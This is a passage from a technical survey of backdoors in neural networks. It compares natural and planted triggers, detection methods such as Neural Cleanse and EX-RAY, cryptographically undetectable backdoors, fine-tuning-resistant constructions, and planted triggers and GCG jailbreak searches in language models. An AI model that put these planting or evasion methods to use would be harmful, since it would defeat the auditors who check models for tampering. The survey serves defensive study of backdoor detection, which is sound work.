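| DFST | Change in features | 89.8% | 20 | 17 | 11 |

Benign models have patterns that send most pictures to one class, and the effect also occurs with larger pictures. In a VGG16 network for ImageNet from the official PyTorch website, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to one of the 1,000 classes.

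WaNet was the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural WaNet backdoors don't exist because such distortions of lines don't occur in the real world. But their search approximated the warp with a single layer that alters encoded features, so it may have missed warps that would work. The other rows also require careful interpretation. A natural pattern in the SSBA row meets the same size limit as an SSBA trigger but may not look or work like one.

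All 14 text classifiers also had a natural backdoor of at most ten words with a success rate above 80%. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed one model's answer for about 90% of film reviews. However, the researchers searched only for inserted words and left most other kinds of text trigger for later work. Their claim that most of the 20 planted attacks have natural counterparts is therefore well supported for images but much less so for text.

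### How many there are depends on the limits

The definition gives no value for $\tau$, the minimum success rate, and the rule for accepting a pattern mentions only its size. A different minimum would change the count considerably. In the CIFAR-10 table, 185 of the 220 combinations of model and trigger type reach a 50% success rate, 118 reach 80% and 84 reach 90%. A planted trigger usually succeeds on well over 90% of pictures, so fewer than half of these natural patterns would match its success rate.

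The composite trigger accounts for 20 of the 84. It can replace half the picture, and Tao and colleagues call its success unsurprising. One of the patterns they found resembles part of an airplane. If half of a picture shows a truck and the other half shows most of an airplane, it is hard to call the label "airplane" a hidden malfunction. Without composite triggers, 64 of 200 combinations reach 90%.

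The published rates are also maxima, apparently taken over the five or six target classes that the researchers tried for each model. The maximum is the right figure for an attacker who doesn't care which class the model predicts, because he can pick the easiest one. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose the class he wants, and the natural rates for a class chosen in advance would be lower, perhaps by a lot. In a later test of what is probably the same ResNet-18 (its patch result matches to two decimal places), the filter pattern succeeded on 47.56% of pictures rather than 84.08%, and the input-dependent pattern on 21.02% rather than 50.00%.

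The size limit matters just as much. Tao and colleagues compare a natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture with a planted trigger covering 4.6%, and conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit. But they searched for a small patch, whereas the attacker had no need to make the planted trigger as small as possible. A planted trigger can be a single pixel, and if that were the limit instead of 4.6%, probably few or none of the natural patches would count.

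The number of natural backdoors found also depends on the search method. Three existing tools for finding planted triggers, including Neural Cleanse, found 24, 53 and 65 in the same models, all of them patches. The total of 315 therefore reflects one search under one set of limits and doesn't measure how many natural backdoors a model has.

### Do the patterns come from the data?

If natural backdoors are features that the training data links to a class, models trained on the same data should share them. Tao and colleagues tested this by searching for patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then trying them on five others. Most patterns succeeded more than 70% of the time. A pattern that altered features and was meant to work on every class did worse, but it still changed the answer for about half the images in three of the networks.

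In another experiment, they trained three models on random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and searched each model for a patch that would make it mistake pictures of one class for another. All three patches were mostly blue, and each one succeeded on 80.9–96.3% of pictures when used on the other two models. This fits the idea that the data is the source, but any two subsets share about 80% of their pictures, so training on subsets with no pictures in common would be a stronger test.

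Architecture and training settings also had some effect. Patterns found on a ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on a vision transformer. A pattern found on the transformer contained visible features of the target class, and it succeeded 80.40% of the time on the transformer and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. Some natural backdoors therefore seem to exploit features that other networks also use, while others depend on the quirks of one architecture. Retraining a ResNet-18 with smaller batches lowered the success rate of existing patterns by about 20 percentage points.

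### Colour tones as natural backdoors

Colour tones fit the argument from features best. In *DECK*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for natural counterparts of triggers that alter the whole picture, such as photo filters. Their method also alters a picture's features with a trainable layer between an encoder and a decoder. The same layer produces different pixel changes in different pictures.

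In a benign ImageNet model, one such layer made the model classify 96% of the fish pictures as birds. To a person, the altered pictures still looked like fish, with a different colour tone. The new tones resembled those of real bird pictures, which suggests that the model had learned to use colour as evidence for the class. The layer changed the pictures about as much as two planted photo-filter triggers did, or less, as measured by the distance between the features of the original and altered pictures in a separate network.

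This pattern works on one pair of classes, so it is weaker than a trigger that works on any picture. The model is also partly right to use colour. If photographs of birds tend to have a certain tone, that tone is evidence for "bird", though it shouldn't outweigh the visible shape of a fish. Anyone who calls this a backdoor has to explain why other cases of a model relying too much on background or colour aren't backdoors too.

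Adversarial training made such patterns harder to find but didn't remove them. For one fish picture, the distance needed to change the label rose from 19.97 in the ordinary model to 36.24 in an adversarially trained one. Training against universal perturbations raised it only to 22.85, while training on DECK's own altered pictures raised it to 61.57. Training a model to resist one kind of universal pattern can therefore give it little protection against another.

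The survey found much the same with five adversarially trained ImageNet models. Their training budgets limited the total length of the perturbation. In models trained with small budgets, natural patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time. At the largest budget, 5.0, the search needed a patch bigger than the size limit, but that model's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the ordinary model.

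It isn't surprising that patches survived. If colour values run from 0 to 1, moving every value in a 22-by-22-pixel patch by half the range produces a perturbation of length 19, far above even the largest budget. The natural patches and the adversarial examples used in training both exploit weaknesses in an unpoisoned model, but they change the input in different ways, so robustness to one needn't carry over to the other.

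### Datasets that contain ready-made triggers

The phrase "natural backdoor" also has a different meaning. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used it for everyday objects that already appear beside many other objects in public image datasets. They wanted to make research on physical triggers easier, because photographing people or objects with a trigger is slow. An earlier set of about 3,000 face photographs took months to assemble.

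Their method turns an image collection such as ImageNet or Open Images into a graph. Each point is a kind of object, and a line between two points shows how many pictures contain both. A useful trigger appears often with many other kinds of object, so the researchers look for central points in the graph. They then choose classes that are connected to the trigger but seldom to each other, so that the model doesn't confuse another object with the trigger. In one example the trigger is jeans, and the classes are scarf, skateboard, guitar, high heels and motorcycle, each of which appears with jeans in 81 to 268 pictures.

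The researchers create a backdoor only when they change the labels of the pictures that contain the trigger and train a model on them. For example, they could relabel every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" and leave the labels of the other tables correct. This is ordinary dirty-label poisoning, except that the trigger is already in the pictures, so the attacker doesn't have to add it.

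The results are therefore not evidence that models trained on the original labels have backdoors. The method even tends to select objects that are unlikely to become natural triggers. Because jeans appear beside scarves, guitars and motorcycles, they are little help in predicting which of these a picture shows, and a model is unlikely to learn to link them to any one class. An object that appeared almost only with motorcycles would be more likely to become a natural trigger, but it would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to affect many classes.

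### Does being equally exploitable make them the same?

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both equally well. They compare backdoors to flaws in ordinary software, which are dangerous whether someone put them there on purpose or by accident. This argument gives a model's owner good reason to worry about both, but it is weaker evidence that they are the same kind of thing. "Equally" is also too strong for most of the patterns in the CIFAR-10 table.

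Tao and colleagues' formal definition is too broad to settle the question. It lets the transformation $g$ change each picture differently, which it must to cover input-dependent triggers. But a targeted PGD attack with a fixed starting point is also such a transformation. If it succeeds on most pictures within the size limit, it meets the definition, so almost every undefended model has a backdoor for almost every class. Tao and colleagues say that backdoors differ from ordinary adversarial examples because they use the same transformation on every picture. For this distinction to work, the definition would also have to limit how complicated the transformation can be, or exclude transformations that use the model to compute the changes to each picture. In practice, their search limits the complexity by using a fixed pattern or a small trained network.

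An outsider may also find a planted backdoor easier to exploit than a natural one. Sun and colleagues' method, in which a person copies a patch from an altered picture, worked very well on poisoned classifiers. When Tao and colleagues applied it to a clean ImageNet model, the patches succeeded only about 2% of the time. Using direct optimization, however, they found patches that worked on more than 80% of pictures in nearly all the clean ImageNet models they tested.

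Natural and planted backdoors also seem to differ inside the model, judging by attempts to remove them. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, hardly reduced the success of natural patches. Adversarial neuron pruning and Neural Attention Distillation gave similar results. Tao and colleagues explain that natural backdoors use features the model learned from normal data, so removing unusual neurons doesn't affect them.

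The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is unfair because the two kinds of backdoor were tested differently. Tests on planted backdoors usually check whether the original trigger still works after the repair. For natural backdoors, the researchers pruned the model and then searched for a new pattern. Such a search would probably also succeed on a repaired backdoored model, since it succeeds on benign ones. To learn whether the two kinds respond differently to pruning, researchers could try the old natural pattern on the pruned model and run a new search on a repaired backdoored model.

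## Telling a planted backdoor from a natural one

Suppose a defender finds a small patch that makes a downloaded model label nearly every picture "bird". Trying the patch on more pictures will confirm that the model is exploitable, but it won't show whether someone planted the weakness, because Tao and colleagues found that models trained on clean data have such patches too. Even if someone did plant a backdoor, the patch could be a trigger for it other than the one the attacker chose, or a trigger for a natural backdoor that the attacker knows nothing about.

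An owner who only wants a safe model has to fix the weakness whether it is planted or natural. Someone deciding whether to trust the supplier needs to know whether the supplier planted it. A defender who wants to block the attacker's inputs needs the actual trigger, or at least a pattern that has the same effect on the model.

The finished weights hold no record of the model's history, so detectors can only look for traces that planting tends to leave, such as an unusually small pattern or neurons that are unusually sensitive to small weight changes.

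### Searching for the smallest pattern

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, take each class $t$ in turn and search for the smallest pattern that sends nearly all clean pictures to it:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x L\big(f(x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

This uses the pasting formula for a patch, except that the mask $m$ can take any value from 0 to 1, which lets gradient descent adjust it. The sum of the mask's values, $\|m\|_1$, is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs to keep the pattern small while still working on more than 99% of the pictures.

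If an attacker planted a nine-pixel trigger for "bird", the smallest pattern for that class should need about nine pixels at most. Classes without such a shortcut should need many more. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the sizes $s_t$ using an anomaly index:

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

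The table gives made-up pattern sizes, in pixels, for two ten-class models. The first has a planted trigger for "bird". The second is benign but has learned to treat antlers as very strong evidence for "deer".

| Class | Backdoored model | Benign model |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 62 | 62 |
| Car | 70 | 70 |
| Bird | **9** | 57 |
| Cat | 48 | 48 |
| Deer | 55 | **12** |
| Dog | 52 | 52 |
| Frog | 66 | 66 |
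| Horse | 58 | 58 |
| Ship | 74 | 74 |
| Truck | 64 | 64 |
| Median | 60 | 60 |
| MAD | 7 | 7 |
| Index of the smallest pattern | 4.9 | 4.6 |

In the backdoored model, "bird" is 51 pixels below the median, which gives it an index of 51 / (1.4826 × 7) ≈ 4.9, and the method correctly flags it. In the benign model, "deer" has an index of 4.6, so the method flags it too, although no backdoor was planted. The two indices are too close for any threshold to separate them reliably.

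Natural backdoors can also hide a planted one. If cat, deer, dog and horse in the backdoored model all had natural patterns of 12 to 17 pixels, the median would fall to about 40 and the MAD would rise to 26. The index for "bird" would then be only 0.8, and the method would miss the planted trigger.

### How well inversion works

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that classified digits, traffic signs or faces, along with a benign counterpart of each. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every benign one. But in two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that the attacker hadn't targeted, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition model.

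That many wrong flags isn't surprising with so many classes. If pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would have patterns small enough to be flagged by chance. A model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 wrong flags, and a ten-class model would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one. The benign face model had no flagged class, so its pattern sizes can't have followed a bell curve closely.

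The same experiments compared the patterns the search recovered with the attackers' triggers. The last two models have backdoors from the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons.

| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube faces, patch | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig faces, patch | 576 | 171 |
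| Faces, Trojan square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

For the four patches, the recovered pattern was in the right place and looked roughly like the trigger. For the Trojan triggers, it was somewhere else, looked different, and was a sixth to an eleventh of the size. So inversion can find the right class without finding the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues report that the recovered patterns still activate the neurons most associated with the trigger, although only about half as strongly in the two Trojan models. They measured this in the second-to-last layer, where some overlap might occur just because both patterns lead to the same label.

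Larger tests went much worse. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran Neural Cleanse on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by a US intelligence research agency. Sun and colleagues also used models from this collection. Neural Cleanse flagged 180 of 252 backdoored models, but also 332 of 552 benign ones. It was right about half the time, while calling every model benign would have been right 69% of the time.

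The TrojAI images partly explain this. They show synthetic traffic signs on street backgrounds, and two classes may both be blue octagons that differ only in a small central symbol. The smallest pattern that turns one class into the other is a copy of that symbol, which is about as small as a planted trigger. Planted triggers in the same set covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner meant to catch them all has to accept large patterns. When Liu and colleagues raised the size limit of another scanner, ABS, to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 benign models.

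### Does the pattern just supply features of the target class?

A pattern's content, which its size does not reveal, can help tell a planted backdoor from a natural one. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels made a benign ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contained what looked like a junco's eye and beak, whereas a planted trigger is usually unrelated to the class it produces. EX-RAY uses this difference to filter the patterns that a scanner finds.

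Suppose a scanner reports a pattern that turns trucks into birds. EX-RAY picks a hidden layer and calls the network's computation up to that layer $g$ and the rest $h$. It then does the following:

1. It looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates trucks from birds. The set is a mask $M_1$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. If $x_v$ is a truck and $x_t$ a bird, copying the masked activations from the bird to the truck must change the truck's label,
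$$h\big(g(x_v) \odot (1-M_1) + g(x_t) \odot M_1\big) = \text{bird},$$
and copying them the other way must turn the bird into a truck.
2. It finds a second mask $M_2$ in the same way, this time between plain trucks and trucks with the pattern on them.
3. It calls the pattern natural if the two masks overlap enough:
$$\textstyle\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta\, \min\left(\sum M_1,\, \sum M_2\right).$$

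For example, let $M_1 = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$. A pattern with $M_2 = (1,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$ overlaps $M_1$ by 1.3, the full total of the smaller mask, so the pattern works through the features that already distinguish birds from trucks. A pattern with $M_2 = (0,\ 0.2,\ 1,\ 1)$ overlaps $M_1$ by only 0.2 out of a possible 1.5, so it uses mostly other features and is probably planted. Two masks can differ by chance and still have the same effect, so EX-RAY also classifies a pattern as natural if each mask can replace the other and still change at least 80% of the labels.

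The copying has to work in both directions because a pattern can produce "bird" by adding evidence for "bird" or by suppressing evidence for "truck". Comparing activations directly is less reliable. In one pair of TrojAI models, pictures with the planted trigger were at a distance of 0.59 from the target class, compared with 0.74 for pictures with the natural trigger.

The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to a scanner. Each cell gives the count before and after.

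| Models and trigger | Scanner | Benign models flagged | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | ABS | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 |
| TrojAI round 2, photo filter | ABS | 293 → 32 of 552 | 260 → 204 of 276 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon | ABS | 208 → 46 of 504 | 235 → 200 of 252 |
| TrojAI round 3, photo filter | ABS | 334 → 39 of 504 | 213 → 149 of 252 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | ABS | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 |
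| TrojAI round 4, photo filter | ABS | 376 → 46 of 504 | 331 → 242 of 361 |
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | Neural Cleanse | 332 → 73 of 552 | 180 → 127 of 252 |
| ImageNet, patch | ABS | 7 → 0 of 17 | 7 → 7 of 7 |

EX-RAY cut false alarms by at least 78% in every row, but on TrojAI it also made the scanners miss 15–30% of the backdoored models they had caught without it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a scanner with the first row's error rates would raise about 42 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. Adding EX-RAY would reduce that to about five.

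Liu and colleagues set generous size limits to produce many natural patterns, so the false-alarm counts before EX-RAY are higher than a carefully tuned scanner would give. With settings tuned on the training models, EX-RAY still raised ABS's AUC on the competition's held-out models from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The ImageNet result is less informative than it looks, because simply comparing activations also separated those 24 models perfectly.

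EX-RAY assumes that natural triggers resemble features of the classes and planted ones do not, and it fails when this is false. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in whether the border was red or white. The trigger therefore resembled a class feature, and EX-RAY classified it as natural. In one benign model, the two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance changed the label. The pattern resembled neither sign, so EX-RAY classified it as planted.

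An attacker can also aim for this kind of failure. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model with an extra loss term that makes triggered pictures produce activations like those of real target-class pictures. With this term at moderate strength, the trigger kept an ASR of 99% and clean accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but detecting the model meant wrongly flagging 20% of benign models. At ten times that strength, the false-alarm rate rose to 65% and clean accuracy fell to 82%.

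### Making natural shortcuts longer

Another approach changes the benign models so that their natural patterns are no longer small. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues define the distance from one class to another as the size of the smallest pattern that makes a model classify most pictures of the first class as the second. They measured three such distances in a benign ImageNet model and one in each of three poisoned models. The six distances ranged from 615 to 1,058 (summed over the three colour channels), and the smallest and largest were both in the benign model.

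Their method, MOTH, increases these distances by further training. It picks a pair of classes, such as turtle and bird, and finds the smallest pattern that makes the model mistake each class for the other. It stamps these patterns on the pictures, trains the model to keep the correct labels, and then picks another pair. A scheduler chooses the pairs whose distance can grow the most. Turtles and birds look very different, so their distance can grow a lot, while the distance between cats and dogs soon reaches a limit.

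Across 22 model architectures, MOTH increased class distances by 178% on average and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. Ordinary adversarial training also increases class distances, but by less. It raised the dog-to-cat distance in the ImageNet example from 1,058 to 1,598, while training on universal perturbations raised it only to 1,118.

To prevent the false alarm in the ten-class example, hardening has to lengthen the shortest distances more than the others. If every distance in the benign model grew by 178%, the median and the MAD would grow by the same factor and the index for "deer" would still be 4.6. The scheduler should lengthen the shortest distances most, and the measured results suggest that it does. MOTH reduced one scanner's false positives by 81.25%, although that equals 13 out of 16, so the number of models behind it may be small. Tao and colleagues report that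 *DECK*, which trains models in a similar way, removed all the false positives of a leading TrojAI scanner.

Hardening can't reveal whether an existing model has a planted backdoor, because it removes planted backdoors as well as natural ones. MOTH cut the average attack success rate of planted backdoors from nearly 100% to 1%. Hardening can, however, help detect later tampering. If a trusted publisher hardens a benign model and publishes its class distances, anyone who then poisons a copy will make one of those distances conspicuously short. A buyer who doesn't trust the publisher can't rely on this check.

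A model's response to repair might also help show whether its backdoor was planted. Liu and colleagues trained five benign and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patterns a scanner had found in each, then searched again. The average pattern grew from 26 to 60 pixels in the benign models and from 19 to 97 in the backdoored ones, although the benign models lost more accuracy. This comparison is fairer than the pruning tests on natural backdoors because it includes a new search in both kinds of model. Ten models are too few to establish a usable detector, but the result is a reason to run a larger test.

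### Is a trigger anything more than a feature?

EX-RAY and MOTH both assume something about how planted triggers differ from natural features. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defence must make such an assumption. They consider a defender who has the training set and wants to find the poisoned images in it.

Their argument rests on two examples. First, they poisoned ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels alone. A model trained on this data is more likely to answer "cat" when someone adds a hat to another picture. But the poisoned pictures are plausible and correctly labeled, and an unpoisoned dataset might happen to contain many like them. Second, a tennis ball can work just like a trigger for a model trained on unmodified ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls. Adding one to a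 picture of something else can make the model answer "tennis ball".

A method that looks only at the data would have to flag the hats and ignore the tennis balls, but nothing in the pictures shows which was planted. Earlier work on poisoned data avoided this problem by assuming that the clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, so that the poison stands out, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

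This argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, and it applies only to a defender with no outside information. Someone with a trusted older copy of the dataset can see that the hats are new. EX-RAY also uses outside information, because it relies on clean pictures of each class. If those pictures include no cats in hats, a hat isn't one of the features that separate cats from dogs, and EX-RAY could in principle classify it as planted.

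Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

- Poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups in the network's internal features.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size. Neural Cleanse belongs here.
- Poisoned pictures don't help the model classify clean ones.
- The clean data has enough strong, common features that a model can do well even if it ignores anything rare.

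An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Clean-label poisoning, for instance, can violate the third.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

In place of these, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature $\phi$ is here anything a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on pictures with the feature, measured as the margin in favour of their training label, when exactly $k$ other pictures with the feature were in its training set. The strength is the gain from one more such picture:

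$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

If the attacker poisoned $p$ pictures, the assumption is that for some fraction $\alpha$ and some $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that appears in $p$ pictures. The reasoning is that a trigger does nothing when no poisoned pictures are in the training set and works well when all $p$ are, so its output must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one.

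That last step justifies looking for the most exploitable feature in the data, not specifically for a planted one. On a dataset that nobody poisoned, the method would still pick out a strong natural feature and remove the images that contain it.

To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training picture affects the model's output on every other. Pictures with the trigger strongly support each other, so the method searches for groups with the most mutual support and removes the pictures that appear in them most often.

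In seven of eight poisoning experiments, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of at least 0.97. The AUC was 0.61 in the other experiment, which used dirty-label poisoning at 5%. A random half of that training set contains about 1,250 poisoned pictures. After training on that many, the model had learned the trigger so thoroughly that adding one more made no difference, which put the trigger's estimated strength close to zero. With random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, the AUC rose to 0.99.

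An output that rises steeply somewhere may not be steep where the defender measures it. The researchers could correct the subset size because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a real defender wouldn't know this and would have to try several sizes.

Removing the suspicious pictures and retraining raised the models' accuracy on triggered pictures from 11–76% to 83–85% across the eight experiments, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A competing method, which assumes that poisoned pictures don't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of the experiments and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. But in the experiment with a plain clean-label patch in 10% of the pictures, it reached only 71% accuracy on triggered pictures, compared with 85% for the new method.

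### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khaddaj and colleagues show that an ordinary trigger is hard to find without assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a stronger result about specially designed ones. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and the bank may run any test that finishes in a reasonable time.

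The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A secret key signs messages, and anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature but not to produce one. The company adds a signature check to the model. On a picture, the check could read the lowest bits of all the colour values as a possible signature of the rest of the picture. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these bits, more than enough for a signature, and changing them moves each colour value by at most one step out of 255.

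Trigger inversion and PGD would both fail against this signature-based backdoor. They need a faint or partial trigger to have a faint effect, but an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, which most of cryptography also requires. If they do, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

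However, an expert who reads the network's weights might notice the signature check. The second construction closes that gap, for a simpler kind of model. It is a network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the vectors $g_i$ are random. The company runs the correct training procedure on the correct data, but draws the $g_i$ from a rigged distribution. It chooses them so that for a secret vector $k$, every product $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. The sum reverses too, and so does the model's answer.

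Telling the rigged vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Newer encryption schemes also rely on these problems being hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a sparse signal in noisy data.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
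|---|---|---|
| Works on | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumes | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Observer who can only query the model | Can't find an input where it differs from the original | Can't tell it from an honestly trained model |
| Observer who also has the weights | May recognize the signature check, but can't use it | Still can't tell, even with the training data |
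| Observer who sees an input before and after the trigger | Can't trigger a new input | Can trigger any input, since the difference is the key |

The bank can still correctly measure accuracy on held-out applications, because inputs that activate the backdoor almost never occur by chance. But it can't infer from good test results that no backdoor exists. Tests of adversarial robustness have the same limit. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them. The altered model then has an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust model.

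Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples:

- An attacker can plant a backdoor even if the training method guarantees a model without adversarial examples.
- Using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may be able to find a natural adversarial example.
- The backdoor can get in through the random numbers alone, so proof that the company ran the right training procedure doesn't rule it out.
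- The trigger can be much smaller. For inputs with $d$ values, it needs a change of about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples.

The need for a key most clearly distinguishes these backdoors from the others in this literature. Outsiders can often activate an ordinary patch backdoor without knowing the trigger, but they can't activate a signature-based backdoor without the key. The random-feature backdoor's key stays secret only until someone sees the backdoor in use.

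The difference in size is less clear. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 and $d^{0.1}$ is about 2.2, but these describe how the sizes grow with $d$ and leave out constant factors. The $\sqrt{d}$ results also show only that an adversarial example exists within roughly that distance, and there may be closer ones. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a PGD perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7, which is less than 2.2.

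### Neutralizing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is impossible, a defender might try to disable the backdoor without finding it. The obvious way is fine-tuning, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can protect against it. The attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing. A zero gradient would look odd to anyone who computed it, so this protection makes the tampering somewhat easier to notice. The paper left open whether the random-feature backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

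The bank could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model correctly, and supply the random numbers itself. Such proofs take the company far more work than the training does. They also make sense only if the bank already knows which training procedure it wants and is buying only the computing power.

The third option is to smooth the model with random noise, much as Sun and colleagues did to make triggers visible. The smoothed model's output can't change much between inputs that are closer together than the noise level $\sigma$, no matter how the attacker built the original model. This protects the bank from any trigger much smaller than $\sigma$. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger larger than it.

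In 2024, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that a defender can sometimes do better by using knowledge of the task. If the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can query the model at random points related to the input and compute the answer from its outputs. The attacker can't control those points, so the trigger has no effect. The method works without access to the weights and without detecting the backdoor, but it is hard to see how it would apply to photographs, whose labels follow no such rule.

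## Planted triggers and adversarial prompts in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A trigger planted in such a model is usually a short sequence of tokens, and it changes what the model writes rather than which label it picks. The planted response may be a fixed string or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code or answering harmful requests that the model normally refuses. A prompt that gets past those refusals is called a jailbreak, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

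The text equivalent of an adversarial perturbation is a string of tokens found by searching for ones that make the unwanted output more likely. PGD doesn't carry over directly, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel value can be moved by eight steps out of 255. The search has to replace whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about $4 \times 10^{67}$ strings of 15 tokens. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and co-authors proposed in 2023. It uses the gradient only to guess which replacements might help, then runs the model to check them. Researchers limit the string's length instead of its distance from a clean input, so there is no obvious counterpart to robust accuracy at a small perturbation budget.

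### Recovering triggers when the output is known

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which tested whether people could find triggers planted in two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organizers fine-tuned each model to produce 100 harmful target strings, and planted ten triggers for each string. For example, an innocent sentence could trigger a damaging computer command. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

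The organizers scored each entry in two ways. Recall measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers:

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\,\max_k\,\text{BLEU}(g_k, t_j).$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_{10}$ are the planted triggers for one target, the $g_k$ are the entrant's guesses for it, and BLEU scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. An entrant who found two of the ten triggers exactly, and nothing resembling the other eight, would score 0.2. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) is the average overlap between the target string and what the model writes after a guess, whether or not the guess is a planted trigger.

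| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | Not reported |
| Three baseline searches | 0.105–0.131 | 0.030–0.056 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another discrete search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no entrant correctly identified the planted triggers. Their team could make the model produce nearly every target output, but its guesses were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were.

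Nobody counted how many unplanted strings produce the target outputs, but the winning entry gives a lower limit. Each team submitted 20 strings for each of the 80 targets, or 1,600 in total. Nearly all of the winner's strings worked and few, if any, were planted, so the entry contained about twice as many working strings as the 800 triggers the team was meant to find.

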